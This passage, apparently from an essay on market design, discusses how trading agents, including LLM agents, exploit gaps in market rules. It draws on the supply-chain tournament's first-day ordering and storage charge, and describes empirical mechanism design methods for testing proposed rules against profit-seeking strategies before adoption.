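The argument for revising market rules is that gaps in them can persist indefinitely. In the 2003 tournament, large first-day orders were each agent's best response, and average-bid auctions gave firms a lasting reason to coordinate. Participants may also keep a gap secret. Nobody discussed first-day buying on the tournament's message boards, possibly because the teams recognised its strategic value. Operators therefore have to search their own records for gaps or reward people who report them.

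When a market uses recent prices to revise its rules, agents can also manipulate those prices. Suppose a market limits opening asks to 110% of last month's average price. A supplier with a quarter of all sales raises its price by 8, which raises the average by 2 and next month's limit by 2.2. The supplier may lose some sales now, but the higher limit lets it take more from hurried buyers later. If several suppliers do the same, the limit can rise every month even if costs don't change.

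The supply-chain game suggests that what a rule revision changes matters more than how severe it is. A higher storage charge made the unwanted behaviour more expensive but left the low first-day prices that caused it. Holding back capacity and changing how suppliers responded to requests reduced the advantage of buying first. An equivalent change to the maximum step would remove the advantage of an extreme opening offer rather than fine agents for opening high.

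How quickly agents adapt also affects the choice. People had to rewrite the tournament's agents, and the organisers made their main revisions once a year. A firm can change an LLM agent's prompt in minutes. If agents find a way around each revision within a day, a monthly revision offers little protection, and the operator would do better with a rule that leaves less to exploit, such as a fixed price. If agents adapt more slowly, a scheduled annual review could keep most of a fixed rule's predictability while letting the operator close gaps.

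### Testing a rule on agents first

An operator can look for strategic responses before it adopts a rule. MacKie-Mason and Wellman describe a method for markets that are too complex to solve with mathematics alone. It has four steps:

1. Collect a set of strategies that agents might use.
2. Simulate the market with different combinations of these strategies and record what each agent earns.
3. Find the combinations in which no agent would earn more by switching.
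4. Examine what happens in those combinations.

To compare versions of a rule, the operator repeats the process for each one. The operator chooses a setting θ, such as the maximum step, to maximise W(s*(θ), θ), where s*(θ) is the stable behaviour under that setting and W measures how well the market achieves its goal. If a setting has several stable outcomes, a cautious operator judges it by the worst one.

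A small example shows why the stable outcomes matter. Suppose the cost is again 40 and the ceiling 120, and each side may move its offer by at most 5 in each of nine moves. This limit also applies to accepting an offer. Both sides choose their opening offers at the same time, then concede as fast as they can. If their offers meet, they trade halfway between the opening offers.

| | Buyer opens at 45 | Buyer opens at 70 |
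|---|---|---|
| Supplier opens at 115 | price 80; supplier gains 40, buyer 40 | price 92.5; supplier gains 52.5, buyer 27.5 |
| Supplier opens at 160 | no deal; both gain 0 | price 115; supplier gains 75, buyer 5 |

Two combinations of openings are stable, meaning that neither side can gain by switching. The two sides split the surplus equally if the openings are 115 and 45, but the buyer gets only 5 if they are 160 and 70. An operator that tested the rule only with moderate openings would conclude that it worked well.

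Kiekintveld and colleagues applied this kind of test to the 2004 storage charge. They let each of six copies of Deep Maize multiply its usual first-day order by 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 1.5, and looked for combinations in which no agent could gain more than $2.5 million by switching. At the average charge used in 2004, first-day orders in the most stable combinations took up about a third to a half of the suppliers' capacity for the entire game. The researchers wanted this to be below about a fifth. A simple projection suggested that an annual charge of 320% of a part's value would be enough, but in simulations at that level the share was still about a third, and the agents almost always lost money. Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman conclude in *Empirical Mechanism Design* (2006) that no reasonable setting would have been likely to work. If the organisers had known this beforehand,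 they could have skipped the charge and changed the suppliers' behaviour a year earlier.

The test took 2,670 games over six months and covered only about 10% of the possible combinations. Later work made such tests more practical. Jordan and colleagues reduced the number of combinations of six strategies from 462 to 56 by assigning strategies to pairs of agents instead of individuals. In another paper called *Empirical Mechanism Design*, Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues (2020) estimate stable behaviour with statistical bounds on the error and use an optimisation method to choose which settings to try next.

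A test can still miss any strategy that nobody includes. The storage study varied only the size of first-day orders, so it couldn't have revealed FreeAgent's tactic of blocking some components while buying others. Testing with copies of a single agent is also risky. Jordan and colleagues found that every 2005 agent they analyzed performed poorly in games with many copies of itself, and that no combination of fixed strategies was stable. Many experiments with LLM agents pair a model with itself, so their results may not predict what happens when firms can choose between models.

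LLM agents make some of this easier because researchers can run thousands of negotiations between them. Hoshino and colleagues' comparison of matching mechanisms was a step towards testing a market rule in advance. But a test of adaptation would also have to let the agents, or the people who write their prompts, see the results and try again.

Agents used to test a rule should have strong incentives to find gaps in it. Off-the-shelf models sometimes report honestly or concede when a profit-seeking agent wouldn't, so a rule that works with them could fail once firms train their agents for profit. An operator could train test agents to maximise profit under the proposed rule and offer outside teams a reward for beating it. If a team found a profitable way around a three-quote rule, the operator would learn about it before any supplier used it on a real buyer.
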